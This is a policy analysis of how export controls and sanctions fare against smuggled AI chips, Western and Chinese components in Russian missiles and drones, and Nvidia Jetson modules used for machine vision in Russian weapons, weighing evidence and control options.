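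C4ADS also used trade data to trace 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. At $25,000 a chip, the shipments and the university purchases together come to about 600 chips, or roughly one for every 800 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since they include only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

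These records are therefore of little use for estimating the total, but they show who the buyers are. A laboratory with defence ties may need only a few dozen chips, and a control that stopped every billion-dollar scheme could still fail to stop that purchase.

### Budgets and penalties

The Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of $191 million in 2025. It must also enforce every other US control on dual-use exports, including those on Russia. At $25,000 each, the 280,000 chips in Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 would have cost $7 billion, more than 35 times the bureau's budget. CNAS calculates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice the bureau's annual export enforcement budget of $55 million.

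The gap has begun to narrow. Gerut reports that Congress has approved another $44 million for the bureau. The $450 million requested for 2027 would pay for 1,077 positions and double the staff working on export controls.

In the year to May 2026, the bureau announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology sent to China. Of that, $252 million came from Applied Materials for shipping chipmaking equipment and $95 million from Cadence for transferring chip-design technology. That leaves at most about $73 million for all other cases, including smuggled AI chips.

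Whether a fine deters a smuggler depends on the profit and on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that a trader buys $100 million worth of chips and resells them for between $150 million and $200 million, in line with the mark-ups on the grey market. If the authorities catch and punish one trader in four, the fine has to exceed four times the profit:

minimum fine = profit ÷ chance of punishment = $50 million to $100 million ÷ 0.25 = $200 million to $400 million

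Applied Materials paid a fine of twice the value of the equipment it had shipped. At that rate, the fine in this example would be $200 million, barely enough to deter the trader with the smaller profit. The example also makes optimistic assumptions about enforcement. Investigators may detect a quarter of the trade but punish far fewer than a quarter of the traders, and a shell company with no assets cannot pay $200 million.

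Prison is a stronger threat to people the United States can arrest. Conspiring to violate the main export-control law carries up to 20 years in prison, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. The threat of prison does less to deter someone who can stay in China, where Shao reportedly is.

Raising the chance of detection may therefore achieve more than raising the fines. CNAS recommends paying whistleblowers a share of the penalties, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission has done since 2011. That programme has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in April 2025 would create a similar programme for export controls. Such a programme seems well suited to a case like Super Micro's, in which the compliance staff had already put a hold on the customer and a contractor allegedly knew who the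 real buyer was.

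## What the parts in Russian drones and missiles show about sanctions

Smuggled AI chips are hidden from view in data centres, so researchers have to estimate their number from court cases and sellers' claims. The parts in Russian drones and missiles are easier to study, because investigators in Ukraine can recover them from wreckage and often read the brand and date of manufacture. The wreckage shows which parts reached Russia, but not how many the sanctions stopped or how much more Russia paid for the parts it got.

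### Where the parts come from

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) has documented well over 12,000 components since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. In its report with Hayes, it sorted a sample of 3,211 components from Russian missiles and drones by origin:

| Origin | Russian missiles | Russian drones |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign | 52.5% | 67.7% |
| Russian | 36.2% | 7.4% |
| Unknown | 11.2% | 24.9% |

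Unidentified parts cannot explain why the Russian share of parts is lower in drones than in missiles. Even if every unidentified drone part were Russian, the Russian share in drones would be 32.3%, still below the confirmed share in missiles.

The Shahed 136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2, depends almost completely on imports. CAR documented nearly 2,000 components from 20 of these drones between 2022 and 2024 and identified the producers of more than 1,400. All but 15 of those, nine Russian and six Iranian, came from companies headquartered in 13 other countries. The Iranian parts included engines. A weakness of these counts is that an engine and a voltage regulator each count as one component.

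CAR's teams can reach only some of the wreckage, and its condition varies, so they cannot always compare the same part across weapons. CAR therefore warns that its data do not describe the complete make-up of any missile. By April 2025 it had examined 18 Kh-101 cruise missiles but only one Oreshnik ballistic missile, so an average for "Russian missiles" may mostly describe a few common models.

A component's brand also doesn't always show where it came from. About a third of the components from Russian weapons carry the marks of American-owned companies, but some of these marks are fake. The Kyiv Independent's *American, European microchips found in Russia's latest missile-like drone* reports that Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, believes around 30% of the Western-branded chips in Russian weapons could be counterfeits or unauthorised extra production from Asian factories.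 If he is right, and if the rate is the same for American brands, about one in ten components in Russian weapons carries the name of an American company that never sold it, and export controls on that company would not have stopped it.

### One Kh-69 missile

The most striking evidence that Russia has replaced foreign parts comes from one Kh-69, an air-launched cruise missile. Ukrainian forces recovered it on 28 August 2024 after an attack near Kyiv. CAR concluded from the missile's markings that Russia built it between April and June that year, and sorted 466 of its components by year of manufacture. Russian companies made 29% of the components produced in 2021, 90% of those from 2023 and 94% of those from 2024.

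Supporters can read this as a sign that sanctions work. Russian missile makers used mostly foreign parts in 2021, when they could buy them freely. If they switched within two years, it was probably because foreign parts had become scarce, expensive or unreliable, and the replacements may be worse. Critics can reply that Russia built the missile anyway, and that the controls pushed it to develop its own suppliers, which leaves Western governments with less influence over the next one.

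The figures alone cannot settle whether the sanctions worked, because the two sides measure success differently. If the aim was to make missiles more expensive or less accurate, the relevant evidence is the price and performance of the Russian parts, but if it was to stop production, the relevant evidence is how many missiles Russia builds. A list of components from one missile doesn't include any of this.

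The change was also smaller than the figure of 94% suggests. Just over half of the 466 components were still foreign. About 210 (45%) were Russian parts made in 2023. These were 90% of all the parts from that year, so only about 23 foreign parts date from 2023. The other foreign parts, well over 200, must be from other years, nearly all of them earlier. So the missile's builders were using new Russian parts alongside an older supply of foreign ones.

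Such a pattern could appear without any sanctions. Suppose a factory always uses equal numbers of Russian and foreign parts, but Russian parts arrive within a year and foreign ones spend two to four years with distributors and in storage. A missile from spring 2024 would then contain almost no foreign parts made in 2023 or 2024. To rule this out, investigators would need to examine a Kh-69 or a similar missile built before the invasion. If its newest parts were also mostly Russian, sanctions would explain little of the pattern.

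This explanation probably accounts for only part of the result, because foreign chips have reached Russian drone factories within months. But missile makers may keep larger stocks than drone makers. The 2024 figure is the least informative, since parts from that year had at most six months to reach the factory.

The share of Russian parts also varies by type of component, so the replacement rate for one type is a poor guide to the rate for another. Of the 39 power transistors that CAR recovered from the missile's on-board computer and thermal camera, 30 were Russian. Of its 71 voltage converters, only 20 were Russian and 37 came from American companies.

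A single missile can prove that Russia can build a Kh-69 with many domestic parts, but not how typical that missile is. Work by Conflict Armament Research (CAR) on North Korean weapons shows how much the sample matters. In the first North Korean missile it took apart, CAR linked 75% of more than 290 components to American companies, according to the summary of its field reports. In a later, larger sample that combined North Korean missiles with Iranian drones, the American share was 48%.

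### Other missiles

Russia's Kalibr cruise missile seems to have gone in the opposite direction. Levytska (2026), in *Russia has modified Kalibr missiles used in attacks on Ukraine, Kyiv says*, reports that experts from Ukraine's Defence Ministry took several of the missiles apart. They found that Russia had tried to switch to domestic electronics in 2023 and 2024, but an on-board computer built in 2025 still contained imported parts. Foreign components made up more than 80% to 90% of the guidance system's circuit boards.

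The ministry's experts suggest that the Russian electronics may have made the missile less accurate, so its makers went back to a configuration that they knew worked. If so, sanctions made the missile worse for a year or two, until Russia found a way around them. But the ministry also thinks that Russia has probably not used up the components it bought before the sanctions. The manufacturing dates on the chips would help to show whether they came from this stockpile, which will run out, or were bought more recently, which would mean that the trade continues.

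Evidence on the Iskander ballistic missile is mixed. UNITED24 Media quotes a comparison in which an Iskander from 2025 had fewer American and European components than one from 2022, and more Russian and Belarusian ones. The person who made the comparison called the local chips poor in quality "so far", but saw no effect on the missile's performance.

The Iskander's inertial navigation system, which tracks the missile's position and movement in flight, still looks heavily dependent on the West. B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin* reports that NAKO, a Ukrainian anti-corruption group, found that 78% of the components it identified there were American. The rest came from Japan, Taiwan and Switzerland. These percentages would fit a total of just 32 components, 25 of them American, so they are weak evidence about the missile as a whole. The findings do show that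 Russia had not replaced the chips that convert and process signals, though it had replaced simpler parts elsewhere. NAKO regards the Oreshnik as Russia's most domestically produced missile.

Sanctions have not stopped Russia from producing missiles. B4Ukraine, which campaigns to isolate Russia economically, quotes President Zelenskyy as saying Russia can build up to 1,300 ballistic missiles a year. Ukraine has an interest in stressing the threat, but B4Ukraine also counts more than 500 ballistic missiles fired at Ukraine between the start of 2026 and late summer.

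### How much the priority list covers

CAR found that the 50 tariff lines of the Common High Priority List cover more than 90% of the components it checked from the Kh-69, North Korean missiles and Shahed-pattern drones. Tier 1 of the list, which consists of the integrated circuits that Russia most needs and cannot easily make, covered about 40% of the Kh-69's components and more than 25% of the Shaheds'.

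CAR calls this assessment indicative because it could not assign every component to a single customs code. Exporters have the same difficulty, and companies in different countries often use different codes for the same product, so the list may cover a part in one shipment but not in another.

High coverage was also to be expected, because the list concentrates on goods that investigators regularly find in Russian weapons and its categories are broad. Hayes describes the goods it covers as a "poorly targeted subset" and thinks it is too early to judge the list's effect. Coverage shows that governments have identified the right kinds of part, but not that exporters have sold fewer of them to Russia. Some of the parts in CAR's sample also left the factory before the list existed.

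A few items fall outside any list of this kind. According to *Европейские компоненты в российском оружии* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНН, journalists reported in November 2026 that they had found SIM cards from Tele2 and Telia in Russian drones. The cards had been activated in Lithuania in 2024, and the European Commission asked member states to investigate. Anyone can buy a SIM card in a shop, and the drone builder needs it for a mobile connection, which does not pass through customs.

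### What investigators found in 2026

Ukraine's military intelligence service publishes its own findings on a portal called War & Sanctions. The totals come from DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, for March, from B4Ukraine for August, and from the portal's own page, War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, for November:

| Date in 2026 | Foreign components | Weapon units | Components per unit |
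|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 5,534 | 190 | 29.1 |
| August | 5,816 | 202 | 28.8 |
| 13 November | 6,377 | 214 | 29.8 |

The total rose by 15% in eight months, but the average per weapon hardly changed. Most of the growth therefore came from analysts taking apart more weapons, so it is not evidence that Russia became more dependent on imports. The totals also leave out Russian parts, so analysts cannot use them to calculate a domestic share like CAR's.

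The portal is more useful for comparing individual systems. In October 2026 it listed 37 foreign components in the Kometa, a navigation module that protects Russian missiles, drones and guided bombs against jamming. Of those components, 28 were American and only three were Chinese, according to Militarnyi's *28 out of 37 Parts Made in USA* (2026). The Kometa combines signals from several antennas and filters out those from the direction of a jammer. Militarnyi describes a version that does this with a programmable chip from Altera, an American company. Better filtering requires more antennas and more signal processing, so a poor substitute could matter in this part of the weapon.

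Chinese suppliers are more important in the rest of the drone. The portal found 45 foreign components in the jet-powered Geran-3, roughly half of them American and eight Chinese. In the newer Geran-4, most of the identified parts were Chinese, including the engine, according to Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone*. The change may partly reflect the Geran-4's different design.

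In *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones*, Daly compared two Geran-2 drones, one that struck the Kyiv region in February 2025 and one that struck Ivano-Frankivsk in March 2026. Chinese parts had replaced some of the simpler Western ones, which Daly takes as a sign that sanctions have some effect. But both drones contained interface chips from the American company Analog Devices, microcontrollers from the Swiss-based STMicroelectronics, and USB converters from the British company FTDI. Those in the later drone were newer, made in 2025.

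Two drones are a small sample, and most of these findings come from the Ukrainian government or from groups that want tighter sanctions. But they agree with CAR's independent work that Western electronics are still common in the wreckage. They also suggest that Russia can replace many simple parts and buy engines in China, but still relies on Western designs for much of its signal processing and control. NAKO concludes that governments should concentrate on the components essential to particular weapons rather than try to cut off all electronics. The evidence from the Kometa supports this approach, which is narrower than a list of 50 broad tariff lines.

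### Delay and price

Dates on components give a rough measure of delay. The table compares the newest dated parts reported from three drones with the time when each drone was used or recovered:

| Drone | Part | Made | Used or recovered | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed 136 | Power converter from a company in China | 9–15 January 2023 | 22 April 2023 | About 14 weeks |
| Geran-5 | Clock oscillator from CTS, an American company | September 2025 | January 2026 | 3 to 5 months |
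| Geran-2 | Analog Devices chip | November 2025 | 24 March 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

American parts took at most a few weeks longer than the Chinese one, even though each interval includes the time to build the drone and fly it to Ukraine. But the newest of about a hundred parts shows only the fastest route. Another oscillator in the same Geran-5 dated from February 2024, nearly two years before the drone was used. A factory also has to wait for its last missing part, and the wreckage cannot show how often production stopped.

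Delays may have been longer at first. CAR found no components made after the invasion in Russian weapons until March 2023, 13 months after the invasion began. Sanctions may have interrupted the supply for about a year, until new middlemen replaced the old ones, or Russia may have been using up its stock of older components. Russia kept making missiles in the meantime, since CAR found that cruise missiles fired at Kyiv in late 2022 were at most about two months old.

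There is less evidence on prices. The Kyiv Independent writes that Russia's defence industry has been largely unaffected by the sanctions and "merely faced some price increases", but it gives no percentage. In *Drones*, a study of supply chains for the Royal United Services Institute in London, Tollast (2025) cites reports that prices of some drone components had tripled by early 2024. He attributes this to competition between Russia and Ukraine for the same Chinese parts, so the increase hurt both sides and may have had little to do with sanctions.

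Sources disagree about how easy the parts are to buy. Daly says the components in the two Geran-2s are not readily available on the open market, which would imply a careful and probably expensive procurement operation. DroneXL found transistors of a type used in Gerans on eBay for $29.90. Both may be right, because a single transistor on eBay is no use to a factory that needs tens of thousands. Somebody had also damaged the markings on many of the parts Daly describes, which suggests the people in the supply chain expected investigators to trace the parts.

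### The move to suppliers in China and Hong Kong

Russia needs millions of parts a year. Vlasiuk's rough estimate for 2025 is 2.2 million imported electronic components, which may be too low. According to The Kyiv Independent, Russia built nearly 3,000 Shahed-type drones a month that year, or about 36,000. CAR documented roughly 100 components per drone, so these drones alone would have needed about 3.6 million parts, almost all of them foreign. Vlasiuk may be counting only some types of component, or Russia may have used parts it had already stockpiled.

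Trade records for the navigation company KB Navis show where such parts now come from. KB Navis makes the SN-99, a satellite-navigation unit that CAR has found in several Russian missiles. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says engineers in the Ukrainian city of Smila originally developed the unit. Before the invasion, KB Navis bought navigation equipment from a European subsidiary. The records show that its purchases in Europe stopped immediately after February 2022, while its trade in navigation equipment and microelectronics with one company in China increased significantly. China and Hong Kong already supplied a significant share of its imports, and that share rose further in 2023 and 2024.

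European sales to KB Navis stopped about two years before the United States sanctioned the company in February 2024. The EU and Britain did not sanction it until that November. General export controls and the decisions of European firms must therefore have been enough to end the direct trade, but they did not end the company's access to parts. CAR's published figures are shares of imports, so a growing Chinese share could mean that Chinese supplies increased or only that total imports fell.

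Another Russian company, Morion, continued to use this route after it was sanctioned. It makes oscillators, which provide electronic timing signals, and CAR has found them in the Iskander, Kinzhal and Kh-101 missiles. The United States sanctioned Morion in October 2024 and the EU in February 2025, but trade data show that it was still importing components later in 2025. Suppliers in Europe, North America and Asia sent the goods to a company in China, which shipped them on to Russia. The United States had sanctioned this Chinese company but the EU had not, so a European supplier might still have been able to sell to it lawfully.

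Many of the other middlemen are ordinary traders. The Kyiv Independent found in customs records that Russian buyers get Western chips mainly from sellers registered in China and Hong Kong, with fewer in the United Arab Emirates and Kyrgyzstan. These sellers buy the chips in China, Malaysia, Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines. Japan belongs to the Global Export Control Coalition, so some parts leave a country that applies the sanctions and reach Russia through one that does not. One Moscow importer, Niokr-Trade, advertises an "unlimited assortment of imported electronic components".

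CAR found no evidence that the Chinese or Hong Kong authorities knew of or took part in the transactions it investigated. China's position in the electronics trade would attract such business in any case. China's own export controls offer some evidence of whether its government could stop the trade if it wanted to.

### China's export controls on drones

Tollast cites an estimate that China supplies about 80% of the world market for multirotor drones and their components. No other government is better placed to control them. In September 2023 China began requiring licences for some drones and drone equipment, and forbade the export of civilian drones for military use. It restated its bans on military exports in June and December 2024, and in November 2026 it added licence requirements for specially designed autopilots and engines.

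These rules formally treat Russia and Ukraine alike, but the trade has favoured Russia. Tollast reports that direct drone shipments from China to Russia were worth $14.5 million over six months, 72 times as much as Ukraine's direct purchases. He dates the figure to the first half of 2024, but the New York Times article he cites appeared in September 2023, so the figure probably covers the first half of that year, before the licence rules began. It also excludes purchases through resellers in third countries, which Ukraine used heavily. In October 2023 Ukraine's prime minister claimed that his country was buying 60% of the output of DJI, the largest Chinese drone maker.

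Later evidence suggests that the rules did not end the trade with Russia. Sanctioned Russian firms bought at least €55 million of parts and materials directly from Chinese companies in 2023 and 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Moscow boasts of domestic drone production*. Russia depended on China for at least 41 components of its long-range attack drones. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, concludes that Russia could not keep up its output of these drones without Chinese parts (Ukrinform's *ISW says Russia cannot maintain Shahed drone production pace without Chinese components*).

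robotics.press' *Drone Conflict Assessment* (2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese manufacturers were openly supplying engines and chips for Shaheds to both Russia and Iran, despite US sanctions. This is a third-hand account. A Chinese company with no business in the United States can largely ignore US sanctions, but the sales would also break China's own ban if the sellers knew the parts were for weapons, which is hard to doubt if they were advertising them for Shaheds.

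Documents obtained by Politico suggest that Jilin Chemical Fiber Group, a large manufacturer, may have supplied Russia with 46 tonnes of carbon material for attack drones. The United States and Ukraine have confirmed that the documents are authentic, according to Pressorg24's *ГУР показало иностранные компоненты, которые Россия использует в производстве оружия* (2026). This does not prove that the company knew how Russia would use the material.

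The licence requirement of November 2026 will be a better test, because it lists engines. The Chinese company Telefly makes the jet engines in the Geran-3, Geran-4 and Geran-5, and an engine is much easier to recognise than a voltage regulator. If investigators find new Telefly engines in drones built in 2027, Chinese officials will have either approved the exports or failed to stop them.

### How China's limits affect Ukraine

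China's restrictions have made it harder for Ukraine to build drones but have not stopped it. A Ukrainian drone operator told Tollast that a shipment of Chinese drones in late 2022 was intercepted in a third country, and that the Russians won the bidding war that followed. Russian buyers have also outbid Ukrainians for fibre-optic cable, which is used in jam-resistant drones, after a seller had accepted the Ukrainian bid. Ukraine still assembled about 600,000 first-person-view drones (small craft that a pilot steers through an on-board camera) in 2023 and planned to procure 4.5 million in 2025. Resellers got drones and common parts past Chinese controls, much as they get chips past Western ones.

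Controls may work better on materials than on finished drones. The motors of small drones need strong permanent magnets, which usually contain the rare-earth metal neodymium. China produces around 90% of the world's neodymium, and Tollast reports that it now limits or scrutinizes Ukraine's access to the magnets. One expert told him that magnets from other countries would cost ten times as much. China has also restricted exports of germanium, which manufacturers use in thermal camera lenses, and a North American camera maker reportedly had serious trouble getting any.

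New suppliers will take years to fill this gap. Tollast and a drone expert estimate that the drones Ukraine and NATO plan to buy could require 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027. That is almost 30% of the roughly 2,000 tonnes Europe expected to produce in 2025, and carmakers are first in line for the new supply. Resellers who can hide a few thousand finished drones in ordinary trade cannot create a second source of neodymium.

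Buyers who avoid Chinese parts pay more or accept lower quality. In 2025 some flight controllers that met American rules against Chinese components cost over $90, and matching speed controllers cost another $90. A Ukrainian supplier sold a comparable Chinese set for $70. The Ukrainian-made Kurbas-256 thermal camera has 256 by 192 pixels, about 15% as many as the 640 by 512 sensors that experts consider good, although its high sensitivity partly makes up for this. China can impose on Ukraine the same higher prices and lower quality that Western governments hope to impose on Russia.

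Tollast does not expect Chinese restrictions to threaten Ukraine's supply of cheap drones in the near term. China has not cut Ukraine off completely, and it may not want to, since the sales are profitable and a total ban would encourage other countries to build their own factories. The restrictions so far are therefore limited evidence of what a determined Chinese government could achieve. A country that makes most of the parts can raise its customers' costs, and it has more power over scarce materials than over finished goods. But it will use that power for its own purposes, and China's restrictions have so far hurt Ukraine more than Russia.

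The coalition's remaining advantage is in the more complex chips, and part of it may not last. STMicroelectronics has expanded its production in China, where factories now make STM32 microcontrollers, the family of chips that process flight data in the Geran-2. The Chinese company ArteryTek sells a comparable chip, the AT32. If Russian drone builders can redesign their flight controllers around it, they will no longer need a Western design for that part, and Western distributors will not be able to block the supply by refusing sales.

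## Whether small AI computers can be kept out of weapons

Most of the foreign parts in Russian weapons do routine jobs such as regulating voltage. Embedded AI modules, which let a drone interpret images from its camera, are still rare in the wreckage. Ukraine's War & Sanctions database held 6,377 component records in November 2026, and *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) found only nine for Nvidia products, from seven types of drone and missile. Jackson points out that this is not a count of weapons. One record may describe a part that Russia fits to thousands of drones or to a single prototype.

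### What a module adds to a drone

A remotely piloted drone needs a radio link to its operator, and many drones also use satellite signals to find their position. Jammers can block both. A drone with an AI module depends less on these signals because it can interpret its camera images on board.

The module runs a model that developers have trained on many example pictures to pick out a truck or a fuel tank in new images. It checks new images many times a second and passes the object's position to the flight controller, which steers the drone towards the object. For navigation, the software compares the ground below with stored pictures of the terrain, and a match gives the drone's approximate position.

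The simpler use is guiding a drone through the last stretch of an attack. An operator chooses a target on a screen, and the software keeps the drone pointed at it even if jamming then cuts the link. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* gives the V2U, a Russian attack drone, a speed of 60 km per hour. At that speed, a drone that loses its link 500 metres from the target has to fly without its operator for 30 seconds, long enough for a truck to leave the spot where the operator last saw it.

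With autonomous target selection, the operator only sends the drone to a place, and the software decides which object there to hit. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, Russia and Ukraine had until then used machine vision on a large scale only for the last stretch of flight, after an operator had chosen the target. The same module can support both uses, so an export official cannot tell from looking at a Jetson which one it will be used for.

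Drones can also resist jamming without modules. Those steered through an optical fibre have no radio link to block, so even a perfect ban on modules would not make jammers as effective as they once were.

### The finds, from the Lancet-3 to the S-71M

A module in the wreckage proves that the hardware was on board. To show that a drone chose its own target, investigators also need to know whether an operator could have steered it and what its software did. Only one of the five main finds comes with evidence on the software:

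| Weapon | Find made public | Module | Link to an operator | Did investigators read the software? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lancet-3 drone | March 2023 | Jetson TX2 | Yes | Not reported |
| V2U drone | June 2025 | Jetson Orin | Yes, through the mobile network | Not reported |
| Geran-2 drone, version MS001 | June 2025 | Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit | Radio modem, according to a Ukrainian general | Not reported |
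| Molniya drones in Zaporizhzhia | August 2026 | Jetson Orin | No antenna | Yes, according to Ukrainian officials |
| S-71M missile | August 2026 | Jetson Orin NX 16GB | Not reported | Not reported |

The Lancet-3 is a small attack drone with a warhead of 1 to 3 kg and a range of about 40 km. Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* draws on photographs of captured and dismantled Lancets, some of them from Ukrainian military intelligence. Ukrainian media had shown a teardown in March 2023 that revealed a Jetson TX2, an older Nvidia module. Faragasso's key findings credit the module with letting the drone seek and track objects on its own, but the body of the report calls the AI capabilities "purported" and describes a two-person crew that controls the drone from the ground. The photographs identify the hardware, but it is safer to infer that the module helped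 the crew find and hit targets than that it let the drone do so on its own.

On 9 June 2025, Ukraine's defence intelligence service published its findings on the V2U, a drone Russia was then using on the Sumy front. The service said the drone could "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence" (Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025). Its computer was a Chinese Leetop minicomputer built around Jetson Orin. It had only one GPS module and probably navigated by comparing camera pictures with stored terrain images (Defence Blog, *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*). Russia reportedly flew the drones in groups of two to about six (Long War Journal, *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, 2025).

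Euromaidan Press's description of the V2U as "essentially impossible to jam" is true of its control link only when the drone flies without an operator. Defence Blog reports that the drone had a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile company. A pilot could use that connection to steer by camera, so the hardware does not show who chose the target in any particular attack.

Later that month the intelligence service described the MS001, an upgraded Geran-2. War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) lists its computer as a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit, a module on a ready-made board for experimenters. According to Litnarovych's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech*, the service's analysts believed the module allowed target recognition and guidance in the last stretch of flight. They had not confirmed that it could change the drone's route or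 dodge air defences.

Vladyslav Klochkov, a Ukrainian major general, made much stronger claims on LinkedIn. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*, he called the MS001 a "digital predator" that picks the most valuable target and strikes without outside commands. But his own parts list includes a radio modem. The drone also carried an encoder that digitizes the camera's video, and the analysts thought the drone might send live pictures for targeting in flight. That fits badly with Klochkov's description, although the encoder may only have fed the module. The analysts' account fits the wreckage better than his.

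The evidence that drones have chosen targets without a human is much stronger in Zaporizhzhia, where Ukraine says Russia has tested autonomous drones since May 2026. On 6 July, Russian drones attacked a petrol station there and killed three people. The New York Times (August 2026) based its account on Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators, who had examined the wreckage of a Molniya drone from the attack and of other Molniyas. An operator normally guides this type of drone.

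The group of about six drones had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting radio signals. According to Jackson, Nvidia confirmed to the newspaper that they carried Jetson Orin computers. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so the experts could view its stored terrain images. They also examined the code, which they said showed what kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise.

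The code is stronger evidence than the missing antennas that the drone selects its own target. A drone without an antenna has no operator in flight, but it could still be heading for a fixed point that somebody chose before launch, as older cruise missiles do. Only the software can show that the drone selects an object when it arrives. The experts believe that the operator still programs the site, in this case a petrol station, and the software then picks something there, such as a propane tank.

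The drone that killed the three people exploded before reaching its target, after failing to get round a building near the petrol station, The Insider reports. If the experts are right, the software may have selected a tank, but the drone exploded where it did because of a navigation error.

All of this comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the modules inside two recovered drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians. Jackson notes that the fact-checking site Snopes found no credible evidence that the report was false but withheld a rating because it had no confirmation from Russian forces.

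Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes the deaths as the first that experts believe Russia inflicted without a human in the loop. Ukraine may already have caused such deaths. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report on a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut two years earlier. The drones' manufacturer said ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and two Russian soldiers reportedly died. Ukraine's former defence minister says the country is also testing drones that select their own targets in occupied Crimea.

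On 12 August 2026, the intelligence service announced that the S-71M cruise missile contained a Jetson, but it was more careful about this weapon, saying only that the part "may indicate" the use of AI. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* reports that military analysts think the module processes images from the missile's Chinese camera, so that the missile can detect a target and correct its course until impact. But ArmyInform lists parts of a passive radar seeker, which homes in on enemy radars, among the other components, so the module may have had a different purpose, or more than one.

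### Nvidia's position on resale

Nvidia describes the Jetson Orin as a consumer-grade product for students, developers and startups. It says the modules are not available in Russia and were not designed for military purposes. After the MS001 find in 2025, the company promised to cut off any Jetson distributor that violated US export controls. A year later, after the missile find, it said "we cannot track products after they are sold" and promised "appropriate action" against customers who broke the rules. The later promise covers more companies but is vaguer about the consequences.

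Nvidia also mentioned the many channels for used Jetsons, but second-hand sales explain some finds better than others. HotHardware reports that markings on the missile's processor date its packaging to October 2025, only ten months before Ukraine announced the find. In that time somebody had to finish the module, sell it, get it to Russia, install it in a missile and fire the missile, so a first owner would have had little time to use it. The V2U's Jetson was part of a finished Chinese computer, so Leetop or one of its suppliers had presumably bought it in ordinary trade.

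Jackson cites a Reuters report, based on customs data from C4ADS, that about $17.6 million worth of Nvidia goods entered Russia through Hong Kong between August and December 2023. That total covers all kinds of Nvidia products, including Jetson TX2 systems. If modules at $600 each made up a tenth of the value, about 2,900 of them would have entered Russia in those five months.

### Why the rules for AI chips miss a Jetson

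US rules already forbid sending an Nvidia Jetson to Russia, but they leave a gap because a trader in Hong Kong or China can usually buy one without a licence. *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* (Shilov, 2026) is therefore a little too simple in describing hardware that runs AI models locally as uncontrolled, in contrast to AI accelerators.

HotHardware gives the Orin NX a speed of up to 157 trillion operations per second. If these are 8-bit operations, its score under the US chip rule, which multiplies speed by bit length, is at most:

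157 × 8 = 1,256

The threshold is 4,800, and an H100 scores about 15,800. The rule's second test, for smaller chips with high performance for their size, applies only to products designed or marketed for data centres, so it does not cover the Jetson either.

The difference in price is larger still. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* lists a Jetson Orin for developers and students at $249, so about 100 of them cost as much as one H100. The rule is reasonably well drafted for its purpose of limiting the training and running of large models, but recognising a fuel tank takes far less computing power.

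### What tighter control would cost

Making modules more expensive would achieve little, because they are a small part of a drone's cost. Limiting quantity is a better approach, because each one-way attack drone destroys its computer when it is used. TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components* reports that Russia planned to build 11,000 strike drones in one month of 2026. Equipping all of them would take 11,000 modules that month, or 1,100 orders of ten. Sellers are much more likely to notice that than the few dozen modules a test programme needs.

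Faragasso would start with the distributors. He argues that manufacturers should demand stricter checks on end users and sell critical parts directly, so that one compliance department can spot suspicious enquiries. He found several of the Lancet's parts for sale on Alibaba, the Chinese wholesale site. He would also stop exports of certain key parts to China. *Russian Company Elmak Procures High Priority Items for Russia’s War Efforts*, a report by his employer, the Institute for Science and International Security, shows why: Elmak imported more than $5 million worth of Western electronics, almost entirely through China. More than 90% of the items were in the top tier of the priority list, and exporters may not send such items to Russia.

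Checks on large orders would barely affect most civilian buyers, since a student needs one kit and a small startup perhaps a few dozen. Direct sales would be more of a nuisance, because small customers often rely on a local retailer for quick delivery and support. A ban on sales to China would do by far the most damage. Lawful makers of robots and small computers there would lose their supply and have a strong reason to design their products around Chinese modules. Chinese suppliers would then have a bigger market and more money to improve those modules, which Russia could buy without involving any American company.

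Registration would require buyers to give a name and an intended use. A rule that applied only to customers who bought more than 50 modules a year, for instance, would spare students and hobbyists but miss a network of small buyers. Registration from the first unit would cover that network, but it would mean paperwork, some delay and a loss of privacy for every school with a robotics club. Used modules would still go untracked unless private sellers had to report each sale, as car owners do in many countries. People would probably not accept that for a $249 computer, especially when they could buy an unregistered board from another company.

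Serial tracking would bother civilian users least, because most buyers would never notice that Nvidia and its distributors were recording which unit went to which customer. The records would help with the kind of tracing Hayes describes. Investigators could trace a Jetson more easily than a voltage regulator because there are fewer Jetsons and they cost more. The S-71M's processor was also so recent that its first buyer is probably still in business.

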